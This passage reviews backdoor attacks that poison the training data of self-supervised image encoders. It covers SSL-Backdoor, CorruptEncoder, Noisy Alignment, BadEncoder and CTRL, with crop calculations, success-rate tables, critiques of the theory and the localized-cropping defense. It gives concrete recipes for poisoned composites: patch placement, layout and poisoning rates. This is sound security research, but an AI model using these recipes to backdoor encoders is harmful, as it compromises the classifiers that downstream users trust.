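Small crops fit easily inside the object but seldom cover the whole patch, and large crops barely fit in either half. For this layout the product simplifies to $\left(\frac{s-40}{300-s}\right)^2$ for crops between 40 and 95 pixels and $\left(\frac{150-s}{300-s}\right)^2$ for crops between 95 and 150. Integrating these gives 1.17 and 1.53, and dividing the sum by 150 gives a $p$ of 1.8%. Either view may capture the object, so the chance of a useful pair is $2p$, or about 3.6%.

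By the same calculation, $p$ falls to about 0.1% if the background is only one and a half times as wide as the object, because few crops can contain the patch and avoid the object. With a background three times as wide as the object, $p$ is 0.9%. The peak is fairly flat, so the attacker doesn't need the exact optimal width, but a background that is too narrow lowers $p$ far more than one that is too wide.

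Even with a 3.6% chance per pair, training would produce about 4,700 pairs of the intended kind, because MoCo v2 passes over the 650 composites 200 times and makes 130,000 positive pairs. The definition is also strict, so a crop that contains the patch and a sliver of the dog's ear counts as a failure, though it may well help the attack. The value of $p$ is therefore more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting success rates.

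It can't be a complete account of backdoors either. If a dog fills the whole photograph, $p$ is zero wherever the attacker pastes the patch, yet SSL-Backdoor got 29% of patched images classified as the target category with BYOL.

### Crop sizes in real training

The calculation treats all crop widths as equally likely, from almost nothing up to the full height of the composite. But in real training programs, the standard cropping function draws the crop's area at random, as a share of the picture, and draws its proportions separately, as *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) describes. For SimCLR, Chen and colleagues let the proportions vary from 3:4 to 4:3 and set the minimum area at 8% of the picture. For MoCo v2, Facebook's published code sets the minimum area at 20%, and *You Only Cut Once* (2022) gives the same minimum.

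The crop sizes in the calculation differ greatly from those in real programs. In the worked example, half the crops in the calculation are less than 75 pixels wide and so cover less than 12.5% of the composite. MoCo v2 never makes crops that small. Its smallest square crop on this composite is about 95 pixels wide, the size at which the product peaks, and all its larger square crops give a smaller product. The calculation also leaves out crops larger than half the composite, which can't fit inside the object, while real programs try to make many of them.

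These errors partly cancel. The calculation includes many tiny crops that miss the patch, whereas real training replaces them with large crops that include both halves. Zhang and colleagues also give both views the same crop size, but real programs draw a separate size for each view. A rough recalculation of the example with separate sizes, the real ranges, and a redraw whenever a crop doesn't fit gives $p$ between 1% and 3% for both SimCLR and MoCo v2. The estimate of about 2% is therefore still roughly right despite the inaccurate assumptions behind it.

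The best width is less certain. MoCo v2's crops are never small, so a composite somewhat wider than twice the object might suit it better, and the theorems don't address this. We can be more confident about putting the object at the edge and the patch in the center, because the argument for doing so applies to each crop size separately.

### Success rates on four tasks

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues added 650 composites to a pretraining set of 100 ImageNet categories, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder with MoCo v2 and then built linear probes for several classification tasks. The patch was a 40-pixel square of random colors, and the attacker had three reference objects. Each success rate is the average of three trials.

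| Task for the probe | Target category | Success rate, clean encoder (%) | Success rate, CorruptEncoder (%) | Clean accuracy, clean encoder (%) | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 pretraining categories | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 0.4 | 96.2 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| 100 other ImageNet categories | African hunting dog | 0.4 | 89.9 | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | Havanese | 1.5 | 72.1 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
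| Oxford 102 Flowers | Lotus | 0.0 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

The attack met both of the attacker's goals. Most patched images were classified as the target category, and clean accuracy rose slightly on three tasks and fell by 1.1 points on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the composites do no harm because they still consist of natural pictures, which the encoder can learn from like any others.

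The second row is more surprising than the first because ImageNet's African hunting dogs were not among the pretraining categories. The encoder's only examples of that category were three cut-outs, repeated in hundreds of composites. The probe later had to recognize African hunting dogs in general from the encoder's features, and it still classified nine out of ten patched images as African hunting dogs. The encoder had seen other dogs, which probably helped.

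Zhang and colleagues describe CorruptEncoder as the first attack of its kind to exceed a 90% success rate with three reference images and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Only one of the four tasks in the table exceeds 90%, though two others come within about a point. They also attacked seven target categories in the second task. Success rates ranged from 83.4% for lorikeets to 99.4% for komondors, a dog breed, and averaged 89.4%. Mixing bowls reached 91.4% and ski masks 84.3%, so the method isn't limited to animals. The rates varied far less than those Saha and colleagues found across their ten categories, although Zhang and colleagues averaged over three trials, which would smooth out some of the variation.

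An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which categories the victim will use, so long as the target is among them. Zhang and colleagues tested the same poisoned encoder on three different tasks drawn from ImageNet, all of which included African hunting dogs. The attack's success rate was about 90% or slightly higher on each.

The attack also worked on other pretraining datasets. With MoCo v2, the success rate was 93.4% after pretraining on MSCOCO, whose photographs show several objects in everyday settings, and 93.2% on SUN397, a collection of scenes. On the full ImageNet, the success rate was lower, 74.9%, at the same poisoning rate of 0.5%, even though the attacker had to supply about 6,400 composites, ten times as many.

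CorruptEncoder had higher success rates than PoisonedEncoder, one of the baselines, but the two preserved clean accuracy equally well. With PoisonedEncoder, clean accuracy was 70.0% on the pretraining categories, 61.3% on the other ImageNet categories, 55.2% on pets and 69.9% on flowers, all within a point of the clean encoder. CorruptEncoder's advantage therefore comes from how strongly its composites connect the patch to the target, and the tests of whole reference images suggest that cutting out the object contributes much of that advantage. All these figures come from the paper that introduced the attack, and some later re-runs by other groups produced much lower ones.

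### CorruptEncoder+: keeping the object with its category

A composite ties the patch to three particular dogs, but the attacker needs it tied to the whole category. If the probe doesn't classify those three dogs as African hunting dogs, it will put patched images in whatever category it assigns to the dogs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the attack may fail if the reference objects mainly show features that several categories share.

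The poison can make the problem worse. Training pulls the features of the reference objects toward those of the patch, which looks nothing like a dog, so they may move away from the features of other pictures in the objects' own category.

CorruptEncoder+ adds a second goal to counter this. If $f_{\text{object}}$, $f_{\text{patch}}$ and $f_{\text{category}}$ stand for the features of the reference object, of patched images and of the target category in general, the attacker wants to make the following sum large:

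$$\mathrm{sim}(f_{\text{object}}, f_{\text{patch}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_{\text{object}}, f_{\text{category}})$$

The first term is the goal of the original attack. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the object close to its category. The attacker can't add either term to the victim's training program, so both have to come from the poisoned images.

For the second term, the attacker collects a few more pictures of the target category, called support reference images. The attacker then makes a new kind of poisoned image by joining one of these to one of the original reference images, without a patch, much as PoisonedEncoder joins two pictures. When the two crops land on different halves, training pulls the features of the reference dog toward those of another dog of the same breed. The attacker sets $\lambda$ by choosing the ratio of these images to ordinary composites. In the main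 test, 130 of the 650 poisoned images were of the new kind and 520 were ordinary composites, so $\lambda$ was 1/4.

With five support images, the success rate for African hunting dogs rose from 89.9% to 97.8%. Clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 61.2% for the original attack. Success rose more on the pets task, where CorruptEncoder had done worst, from 72.1% to 93.6%. This fits the explanation, because the pets dataset contains only cat and dog breeds, many of which the probe could confuse with a Havanese.

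Both attacks use the same number of poisoned images in this comparison, but CorruptEncoder+ uses eight reference pictures and the original uses three. More reference objects also help the original attack, so some of the improvement may come from having five extra pictures rather than from pairing them with the first three. A fairer test would use eight cut-out objects for the original attack too.

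## Third position: make the encoder ignore everything but the patch

Suppose an encoder has learned to associate the trigger patch with dogs, and the classifier built on it receives a patched photograph of a panda. The panda still fills most of the picture, and the encoder has learned to recognize pandas from clean images, so the panda can outweigh the patch's effect. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, who devised Noisy Alignment, such a classifier gives "panda" a probability of 54% and "dog" 32%.

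Proponents of the third position argue that the poison must also teach the encoder to ignore everything in a patched image except the patch. They suspect that SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder don't do this, and that this is why data poisoning has worked less well than attacks by someone who controls the training.

### An attacker who controls training

Noisy Alignment is modeled on *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), an attack in which a dishonest supplier takes a finished clean encoder and trains it further with three goals. Patched pictures of every kind should get features similar to those of a reference image. The reference image should keep its original features, so that a classifier still recognizes it. Unpatched pictures should also keep theirs, which preserves clean accuracy.

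Jia and colleagues removed each goal in turn. They used a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with STL-10 as the downstream task and one photograph of a truck as the reference image. Clean accuracy with the original encoder was 76.1%.

| Goal removed | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| Patched pictures match the reference image | 9.5 | 76.5 |
| The reference image keeps its features | 59.2 | 75.9 |
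| Unpatched pictures keep their features | 9.1 | 50.1 |

The goal in the last row is only meant to protect clean accuracy, but removing it also affects how the patched pictures are classified. The classifier gets worse and mislabels the truck, so it puts the patched pictures in the same wrong category.

Chen and colleagues keep only the matching goal and add it to ordinary contrastive training on clean pictures. They treat the other two goals as unrelated to the attack. The table suggests otherwise, although the contrastive loss on clean pictures probably does much the same job of keeping categories recognizable. Let $x_s$ be a picture of anything at all, which they call a shadow image, and let $x_s \oplus p$ be that picture with the patch pasted on it. If $x_r$ is a reference image and $f$ the encoder, the added term is

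$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomly drawn pairs of shadow and reference images.

They also built a version that uses only the usual contrastive loss. Alongside the normal positive pairs, it trains on pairs that join a view of a patched shadow image to a view of a reference image. An attacker who can only post pictures online can't do this, because the victim's program always takes both views from the same picture. On ImageNet-100, this direct pairing had a success rate of 97.3% with MoCo v2, 98.5% with BYOL, 97.7% with SimCLR and 96.1% with SimSiam. BadEncoder did about as well, so the attacker doesn't need a special loss as long as the right views are paired.

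Chen and colleagues' own results contradict their view that such attacks set an upper bound for poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, direct pairing reached only 69% to 80%. Noisy Alignment, which only adds pictures to the training set, beat it with three of the four methods, so direct pairing is better treated as a strong benchmark.

### Splitting the feature vector

The argument for suppressing the panda rests on a piece of geometry. Let $u$ be the feature vector of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be the feature vector of a patched shadow image. Any such $v$ splits into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

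$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v^\top u$$

If the reference image is a dog, $\alpha$ measures how far the patched panda's features point toward that dog. The remainder, $v_\perp$, holds everything else, including most of what marks the picture as a panda. The cosine similarity in the loss becomes

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

Chen and colleagues identify two objectives in this formula, "alignment" (making $\alpha$ larger) and "compression" (making $v_\perp$ smaller). They differentiate the loss and find that either change lowers it. They conclude that training pushes $\alpha$ toward infinity and $v_\perp$ toward zero, so patched pictures gather around the reference direction and lose the features that distinguished them. They consider earlier attacks to achieve alignment but not compression.

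The derivatives are correct, but they don't give two separate objectives. For positive $\alpha$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\alpha$ gives

$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\lVert v_\perp \rVert / \alpha\right)^2}}$$

so the similarity depends only on the ratio of the two parts. Take a feature vector with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\lVert v_\perp \rVert = 0.8$, which has a similarity of 0.6. Doubling $\alpha$ raises the similarity to 0.83, and so does halving $v_\perp$. Doubling both leaves it at 0.6. Nothing in the loss pushes $\alpha$ toward infinity either, because lengthening a vector without turning it changes nothing.

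So any attack that produces alignment also produces compression. Whenever CorruptEncoder makes the embeddings of a patch crop and an object crop more similar, the component of one embedding perpendicular to the other shrinks relative to the parallel component.

The same difficulty affects the measurements that Chen and colleagues offer in support. They followed the features of patched pictures through training and found that the features moved toward the reference images while their total spread (the trace of their covariance matrix) fell. But for vectors of length 1, the total spread equals 1 minus the squared length of their average. If the average reaches 0.9 along the reference direction, the spread can be at most 0.19, so the fall in spread largely follows from the movement toward the reference images. They also made the comparison with SSL-Backdoor, so we don't know whether CorruptEncoder's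 features behave any differently.

A tight cluster doesn't have to be near the target category either. All the patched pictures could share the same large $v_\perp$ and sit close together somewhere else, which is roughly what Dai and colleagues found.

### What should surround the patch

The geometry doesn't determine which pictures the attacker should use, and the panda argument still partly applies to that choice. In SSL-Backdoor, both views usually show the dog, so the encoder can match them without ignoring anything. Suppose instead that the patch appears on a panda in one poisoned image, a teapot in the next and a fire engine in a third, while the other view always shows a dog. The encoder can then match the views reliably only if it relies on the patch and ignores whatever surrounds it.

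For this to work, the patch's surroundings must vary and be things the encoder would otherwise recognize. The other view must also lack them, or the encoder could match the two views by the panda. This is a reconstruction of the argument, which Chen and colleagues don't put in these terms, and none of their experiments on image-only training varies only the patch's surroundings.

The closest test used CLIP, a method that trains on pictures paired with captions, and the results were mixed. Chen and colleagues pasted the patch on pictures and gave them captions that described the target category. The attack's success rate was 87.1% when the pictures showed that category and 100% when they showed other things. The panda argument predicts this difference, since a patch adds little to a picture that already fits its caption. However, when Chen and colleagues put the poisoned images from the image-only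 attacks into CLIP's training data, the success rate was higher with SSL-Backdoor's images (99.9%) than with Noisy Alignment's (91.3%).

The surroundings may not need to vary much. On CIFAR-10, where the attack used about 2,500 poisoned images, the success rate stopped rising at around 200 different shadow images.

### Two whole pictures side by side

Noisy Alignment approximates direct pairing without control of training by putting both pictures into one composite and relying on random cropping to separate them. The attacker's program picks a reference image and a shadow image at random and makes them squares of equal size. It pastes the patch in the center of the shadow image and joins the two squares edge to edge, with the reference image on the left, right, top or bottom. If each square has side $r$, the composite measures $2r$ by $r$. The layout comes from a version of CorruptEncoder's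 crop calculation. A gap between the squares would only add crop positions useless to the attacker.

In outline this is the layout that Zhang and colleagues had already found to be best. The attacks differ in what the halves contain and where it comes from:

| | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target half | An object cut out by hand | A whole photograph, with its own background |
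| Patch half | The rest of a scene photograph | A separate photograph of any subject |
| Shared by both halves | The scene behind them | Nothing |
| Patch | 40 pixels wide, placed at random near the center | 50 pixels wide, exactly in the center |
| Reference images | 3, or 8 for CorruptEncoder+ | About 650 |

The shared scene could weaken CorruptEncoder. A dog's outline doesn't fill its rectangle, so a crop of the dog can include some of the sky that is also behind the patch, and the encoder can partly match the views by the sky. In Noisy Alignment, the two halves of the image come from unrelated photographs. But CorruptEncoder uses many different scenes, so its patch also appears amid varied content. The difference is one of degree, since sky and walls are probably easier to ignore than a panda.

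An attacker with enough reference images can apparently use them whole, without cutting out the object. Cutting it out helped CorruptEncoder a lot, but CorruptEncoder had only three reference images, whose backgrounds would otherwise have recurred in hundreds of composites. With 650, hardly any background appears often, so the target category is again the main thing that recurs in the view paired with the patch.

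### Results on ImageNet-100

Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18 encoders and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The last column of the table gives the figures they label BA.

| Method | Success rate, Noisy Alignment (%) | Success rate, direct pairing (%) | Clean accuracy, Noisy Alignment (%) | Accuracy on patched images, Noisy Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8 | 97.3 | 68.3 | 12.2 |
| BYOL | 71.4 | 98.5 | 79.2 | 10.8 |
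| SimSiam | 97.1 | 96.1 | 66.5 | 2.6 |
| SimCLR | 64.8 | 97.7 | 70.1 | 21.1 |

The poison did little or no harm to clean accuracy. Poisoned encoders scored within two percentage points of clean ones, which scored 66.5% with MoCo v2, 80.1% with BYOL and 66.1% with SimSiam.

Noisy Alignment matched the benchmark with SimSiam but fell 27 points short with BYOL and 33 with SimCLR. These shortfalls may not be inherent to the attack, because Dai and colleagues later got close to 100% with both methods. They got about 85% with MoCo v2.

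The last column gives a rough check on the panda argument. With MoCo v2, 15.2% of patched images stayed out of the target category, and the classifier labeled 12.2% of all patched images correctly, so most of the attack's failures were images labeled by their own content. With BYOL, 28.6% stayed out of the target category. If the probe had labeled these images by their content, its 79% clean accuracy implies that it should have got about 23% of all patched images right, but it got only 10.8% right. Many of the remaining images ended up in categories that match neither the patch nor the picture, so the panda argument can't fully explain BYOL's failures.

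With MoCo v2, the attack worked better when Chen and colleagues used a single arrangement of the halves than when they mixed all four at random, as in their main experiments. Each arrangement alone had a success rate of about 98%, similar to direct pairing, compared with 84.8% for the mixture. They preferred the mixture because they expected it to generalize better. The crop calculation doesn't explain the gap, since the chance of a useful pair of crops is the same in all four arrangements.

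Larger and more modern encoders were no safer. The attack's success rate was 86.9% for a ResNet-50 and 90.5% for Swin, a transformer, although Swin's clean accuracy was only 55.3%.

### Several targets, and less familiar tasks

An attacker can also target several categories at once by giving each its own patch. Chen and colleagues tried this with SimSiam, using poison equal to half of each target category. Success rates were 97.4% and 98.3% for two pairs of categories, 96.7% and 96.5% for two sets of three, and 94.3% and 92.7% for two sets of four. Clean accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 66.4%.

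They attribute the decline to the targets competing for the encoder's capacity. That is plausible, but the sets contained different categories, and some may be harder to attack. SimSiam was also the method on which the attack worked best with a single target, so these figures probably overstate how well the attack works in general. An attack on four categories requires about 2,600 poisoned images, or 2% of the pretraining set.

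The attack succeeded less often when the later task had less in common with the pretraining images. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet-100, the success rate on a different set of 100 ImageNet categories was 77.1% for MoCo v2 and 84.3% for SimSiam. The rates were 59.0% and 52.1%, respectively, on STL-10, and 42.9% and 49.8% on CIFAR-10. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 have only ten categories each, so about 10% of patched images would land in the target category by chance.

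### How much the reference images contribute

A large difference in the number of reference images seriously weakens the comparison with CorruptEncoder. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used about 650 reference images for Noisy Alignment, matching the number of poisoned images. For CorruptEncoder+, they used the few official reference images published with that attack. Noisy Alignment's higher success rate therefore can't be credited to its design alone, because it also had far more pictures of the target category.

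The extra pictures probably matter. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate kept rising until the attacker had about 1,000 reference images, five times the number of shadow images it needed. Extra pictures also helped CorruptEncoder in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the pets task, where adding one support image raised the success rate from 72.1% to 79.7%, and adding ten raised it to 97.9%.

Jia and colleagues found that the attack's success can depend heavily on one photograph, even when the attacker controls training. Replacing the truck in their main test cut the success rate from 99.7% to 11.6% with one alternative truck and 0.2% with another. Using all three trucks together restored it to 99.2%. A large set of reference images protects the attacker from an unlucky choice.

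SSL-Backdoor is a fairer comparison, because it also uses about 650 pictures of the target category. In Chen and colleagues' runs, Noisy Alignment beat it by 45.9 points with SimSiam, 33.9 with MoCo v2 and 30.9 with SimCLR, but by only 1.2 with BYOL. Rearranging roughly the same number of target pictures therefore helped a lot with three of the four methods. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the panda from that of the layout, since SSL-Backdoor lacks both the unrelated surroundings and the separate halves. Isolating the effect of the surroundings would require giving CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment the same reference images and patch, and changing only what lies behind the patch.

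## What ties the patch to the category: a feature both views share, or a match between different views

The researchers who developed the three attacks disagree about which pairs of views tie the patch to the target category. Saha and colleagues think the encoder learns the patch as a sign of the category from pairs with the patch in both views. Zhang and colleagues think the tie comes from pairs with part of an object from that category in one view and the patch in the other, because training pulls their features together. Chen and colleagues apply this explanation to every attack of this kind, including SSL-Backdoor.

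The answer affects whether a defender can stop the attack by changing how training crops images. Taking both views from nearly the same part of the image should stop an attack that relies on a match between different views, but it could leave intact an attack that relies on both views containing the patch.

### The patch in one view only

In ordinary training on SSL-Backdoor's images, some pairs have the patch in both views and others have it in only one, because a random crop sometimes cuts it out. Saha and colleagues isolated the pairs with the patch in only one view by changing the training program, which a real attacker couldn't do. MoCo v2 processes the two views of an image in separate branches. For each poisoned image, the modified program gave one branch, chosen at random, a view of the patched picture and gave the other a view of the same picture without the patch.

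The attack almost stopped working. False positives fell from 461 to 52, and the success rate fell from 9.3% to 1.1%. The paper lists an average of 23 false positives for clean encoders. Accuracy on patched images was 47.2%, compared with 42.5% under the normal attack, and was about the same as with a clean encoder.

One possible reason is that the encoder never learned to recognize the patch. To test this, they added the patch to pictures from random categories, equal to another 0.5% of the dataset, and let it appear in both views of each picture. This didn't help, and the attack produced 47 false positives. But the extra pictures also showed the patch with many other categories, which could have weakened any association with the target.

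The experiment is good evidence that SSL-Backdoor doesn't work through pairs with the patch in only one view, but it is much weaker evidence about composites. In the experiment, both views came from a picture of the dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. Ignoring the patch even helped, because the other view didn't contain it. In a composite, one view may show the patch on a panda or a piece of scenery while the other shows a dog, so an encoder that ignores the patch has little left to match.

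This objection is an inference from the experiment's design, but Chen and colleagues reason similarly in designing their composites. They want the two views not to overlap, because shared content would give the encoder a shortcut.

### A formula for the shared feature

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* contains a formal version of the shared-feature account. Its attack, called CTRL, uses a faint repeating pattern instead of a patch, but the formula applies to any trigger that mixes with a picture. Let $x$ be a picture of the target category, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the picture with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder's features mix in the same way:

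$$f(x_*) = (1-w)\,f(x) + w\,f(r)$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the features. With a plus sign for the second view, the product that training tries to raise is

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-w)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + w^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + w(1-w)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term matches the dog in one view with the dog in the other, the second does the same for the trigger, and the last matches the dog with the trigger. The paper calls this last effect entanglement and argues that it occurs whenever training aligns two views that both contain the trigger.

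The paper's theorem gives a minimum for the effect. It assumes that a well-trained encoder gives two views of the same picture a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, and that unrelated pictures have a similarity of about zero on average. Then the expected similarity between a triggered picture from another category and an ordinary picture of the target category is at least

$$w - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-w)}$$

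If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, this minimum rises from 0.40 at a weight of 0.5 to a peak of about 0.55 near 0.78, then drops below zero at 0.95. It therefore guarantees little when the trigger is too weak or too dominant.

The derivation has a serious gap. It treats $f(x)$, $f(r)$ and the mixture as if all could have length 1, but a weighted average of two vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless the vectors are identical. Requiring the product to be close to 1 therefore already assumes that the trigger's features lie close to the dog's. Contrastive training uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths, so if the dog features match perfectly between views and the trigger features do too, the similarity is 1 even when dog and trigger have nothing in common.

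The mixing model is still useful once we handle the lengths properly. Suppose two crops of a dog have a similarity of 0.6 and the patch looks the same in every view that contains it. The table gives the cosine similarity of the two views in three situations, with a patch weight of 0 or 0.5. In the last row, the scenery has nothing in common with the dog or the patch.

| What the two views contain | Encoder ignores the patch | Encoder detects the patch but doesn't link it to the dog | Encoder detects the patch and gives it a similarity of 0.5 with the dog |
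|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and patch in both | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Dog in both, patch in one | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Patch on scenery in one, dog in the other | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

These values are only an illustration, and real encoders may not mix features so neatly, but they fit the main results. With the patch in one view of the dog, linking the patch to the dog is hardly better than ignoring it. With the patch in both views, most of the gain comes from detecting the patch, and linking it to the dog adds only a little. That could explain why Dai and colleagues found patched images that clustered together without moving to the target category. With a composite, only linking the patch to the dog raises the similarity.

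### A trigger that no crop can separate from the object

CTRL provides better evidence for the shared-feature explanation than the theorem does. Its trigger covers the whole image, so every crop contains both the trigger and part of the original picture. If an attack needed one view of the trigger alone and another of the dog alone, CTRL should fail. But at a 1% poisoning rate, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* reports success rates of 61.9% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% to 39.2% on ImageNet-100.

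The same experiments suggest that the attack needs a pattern of intermediate strength. The researchers added the pattern to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found each one's 100 nearest neighbors among the features of ordinary pictures. As they made the pattern stronger, the share of neighbors from the target category rose from zero to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack's success rate also rose and fell, with a slight lag. This roughly matches the theorem, although a fall in the theorem's minimum similarity doesn't by itself show that the actual similarity falls.

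CTRL also seems to need the trigger to survive in both views. The original experiments didn't use blurring, which can erase a fine pattern. When Chen and colleagues re-ran CTRL with blurring, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 11% to 22%, where chance is 10%. Without blurring, it was 40% to 81%.

The formula is harder to apply to a patch. The proof in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* assumes that cropping and recoloring leave the trigger's features unchanged, but a crop can remove a patch. When the researchers fixed SSL-Backdoor's patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 33–53% to about 11%. So a trigger that both views share can be enough to tie the patch to the category, if it usually survives cropping and recoloring.

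### Taking away the crops

For composites, most of the evidence comes from changing how the training program makes views. Zhang and colleagues did this with MoCo v2, using African hunting dogs as the target category. Without random cropping, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9% to 2.0%, no higher than the 2.2% for a clean encoder trained the same way. The attack failed even though both views contained the whole composite, including the dog and the patch.

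That seems to count against the shared-feature account, but clean accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 31.1%. An encoder that can barely recognize dogs can't link much to them, so the failure might come from poor features rather than missing pairs.

Another run in the same experiment makes poor features a less convincing explanation. When Zhang and colleagues kept cropping but removed all other alterations, clean accuracy fell to 44.7%, but the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time. They attribute the smaller drop in attack success to the classifier misclassifying the reference objects more often.

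Chen and colleagues changed the crops less drastically. They trained on Noisy Alignment's composites with crops that covered at least 80% of each composite. Because 20% of a composite is 40% of one half, every view showed at least 60% of both the reference image and the patched picture.

| Views in Chen and colleagues' test | Clean accuracy (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 66.1 | 82.3 |
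| Crops of at least 80% of the picture | 42.9 | 0.5 |
| No random cropping | 36.1 | 0.9 |

Clean accuracy was 42.9%, close to that of Zhang and colleagues' encoder trained with cropping alone, but here the attack failed completely. The comparison is rough because the attacks and test categories differ, but it suggests that the loss of separate views hurt the attack more than the loss of accuracy did.

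A supporter of the shared-feature account could reply that two crops covering almost the whole picture look so alike that the encoder can match them by layout and colors, without the patch. These tests therefore show that composites need varied crops, but not exactly why.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ContrastiveCrop, which locates the main content of a picture and crops within it. This did not protect against CorruptEncoder, which succeeded 90.8% of the time, slightly more than with ordinary crops. Zhang and colleagues explain that the located area comes to include both the object and the patch, so one crop can still contain the object and the other the patch.

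### Keeping both views in the same neighborhood

Zhang and colleagues designed a defense, localized cropping, to remove the pairs they consider responsible without giving up cropping. The program takes the first view at random as usual, then enlarges the cropped region by a fraction $\delta$ and takes the second view from inside the enlarged region. If the first view shows only the dog, the second should show the dog or something close to it. The second should likewise show the patch if the first shows the patch far from the dog.

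With $\delta$ at the default of 0.2, the success rate was 0.9% for CorruptEncoder and 0.8% for CorruptEncoder+. Clean accuracy was about five points lower than with ordinary cropping (56.3% instead of 61.2% for CorruptEncoder). A clean encoder lost nearly as much, so the drop comes from the defense, not the poison. The table lists CorruptEncoder's results at each setting.

| Enlargement $\delta$ | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
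|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 56.3 |
| 0.3 | 17.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary cropping | 89.9 | 61.2 |

This is much stronger evidence than the runs without cropping, because the encoder still learns useful features. The attack failed on an encoder with 56% clean accuracy, though it had succeeded on one with 45% when cropping was the only alteration. Distance between the two views therefore matters for CorruptEncoder.

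At $\delta = 0.5$, the attack worked almost as well as with ordinary cropping, which doesn't fit the original explanation so well. For example, a composite might have a dog 150 pixels wide and a patch that starts 55 pixels beyond the dog's edge. If $\delta$ measures the increase in the crop's width and the enlargement is centered, a first view inside the dog can gain at most 37.5 pixels on each side, so the second view can't reach the patch. If the first view contains only the patch, the second can include at most a narrow strip of the dog.

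CorruptEncoder may therefore work with pairs in which one view shows the patch and a sliver of the dog, and the other shows more of the dog. A sliver gives the encoder little else to match, so the patch remains useful. The attack probably doesn't need one view with only the dog and another with only the patch. Its success may depend on how hard the two views are to match without the patch, which would also explain why the one-view experiment failed with a dog in both views.

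Localized cropping on composites can't settle the disagreement, however, because both accounts predict that it will work. If both views come from the patch's side of a composite, they share the patch, but only scenery surrounds it. An encoder could learn to detect the patch from such a pair without connecting it to the dog. Saha and colleagues' account requires the patch to appear with the target category, and these crops separate the two.

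### Learning the patch from labels

A patch can become tied to a category without paired views, as it did in the supervised classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on SSL-Backdoor's poisoned data. Supervised training uses each image's label rather than a second view. The poisoned images all had the same correct label, so a classifier could lower its loss by using the patch to predict that label.

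This shows that a backdoor doesn't in general require matching different views, but contrastive encoders may not learn the patch in the same way. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in supervised training, but at about the same pace on both in contrastive training.

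With a supervised model, the features of poisoned images and clean images of the target category formed separate clusters, although the classifier gave both the same label. With contrastive training, the clusters overlapped heavily. Li and colleagues measured the overlap by counting how many of the nearest neighbors of clean target-category images were poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean images of the category.

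They explain the overlap through two links, both of which have to hold. The poisoned pictures resemble clean ones because both show the target category, and they resemble each other because they contain the trigger. When Li and colleagues made a whole-picture pattern stronger, the contrastive attack's success rate rose to 100% and then dropped quickly, because the pattern obscured the content that connected the poisoned pictures with the category. The supervised attack's success rate stayed near 100%, because the label connected the pictures with the category regardless of what they showed.

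This helps the shared-feature account better explain how the encoder goes from detecting the trigger to associating it with the category. It also limits what we can infer from the supervised result. A supervised model can assign the patch the target label even if it stores the patch's features far from the category's, but a linear probe trained on clean images can do so only if the encoder has placed them close together.

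The attack's weak results with Jigsaw, RotNet and masked autoencoders also suggest that it needs a training task that rewards features shared by pictures of one category. Training with labels does this directly, and matching views does it indirectly.

### A test that could separate the two accounts

Testing localized cropping on SSL-Backdoor would be more informative than testing it on composites. Zhang and colleagues report the defense only for CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+. In SSL-Backdoor's pictures, the patch lies on or near the dog, so two neighboring crops will often both contain the patch and part of the dog. If the attack relies on both views sharing the patch, it should still work, and might get stronger because fewer pairs would have the patch in just one view. If it relies on matching a view of the dog with a view of the patch, it should fail, as CorruptEncoder did.

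BYOL would be better than MoCo v2 for this test because SSL-Backdoor's success rate in the original experiments was about three times as high with BYOL, so a drop would be easier to see. The test should also include clean encoders trained with the same crops and several values of $\delta$, since localized cropping lowers accuracy and changes how much the views overlap.

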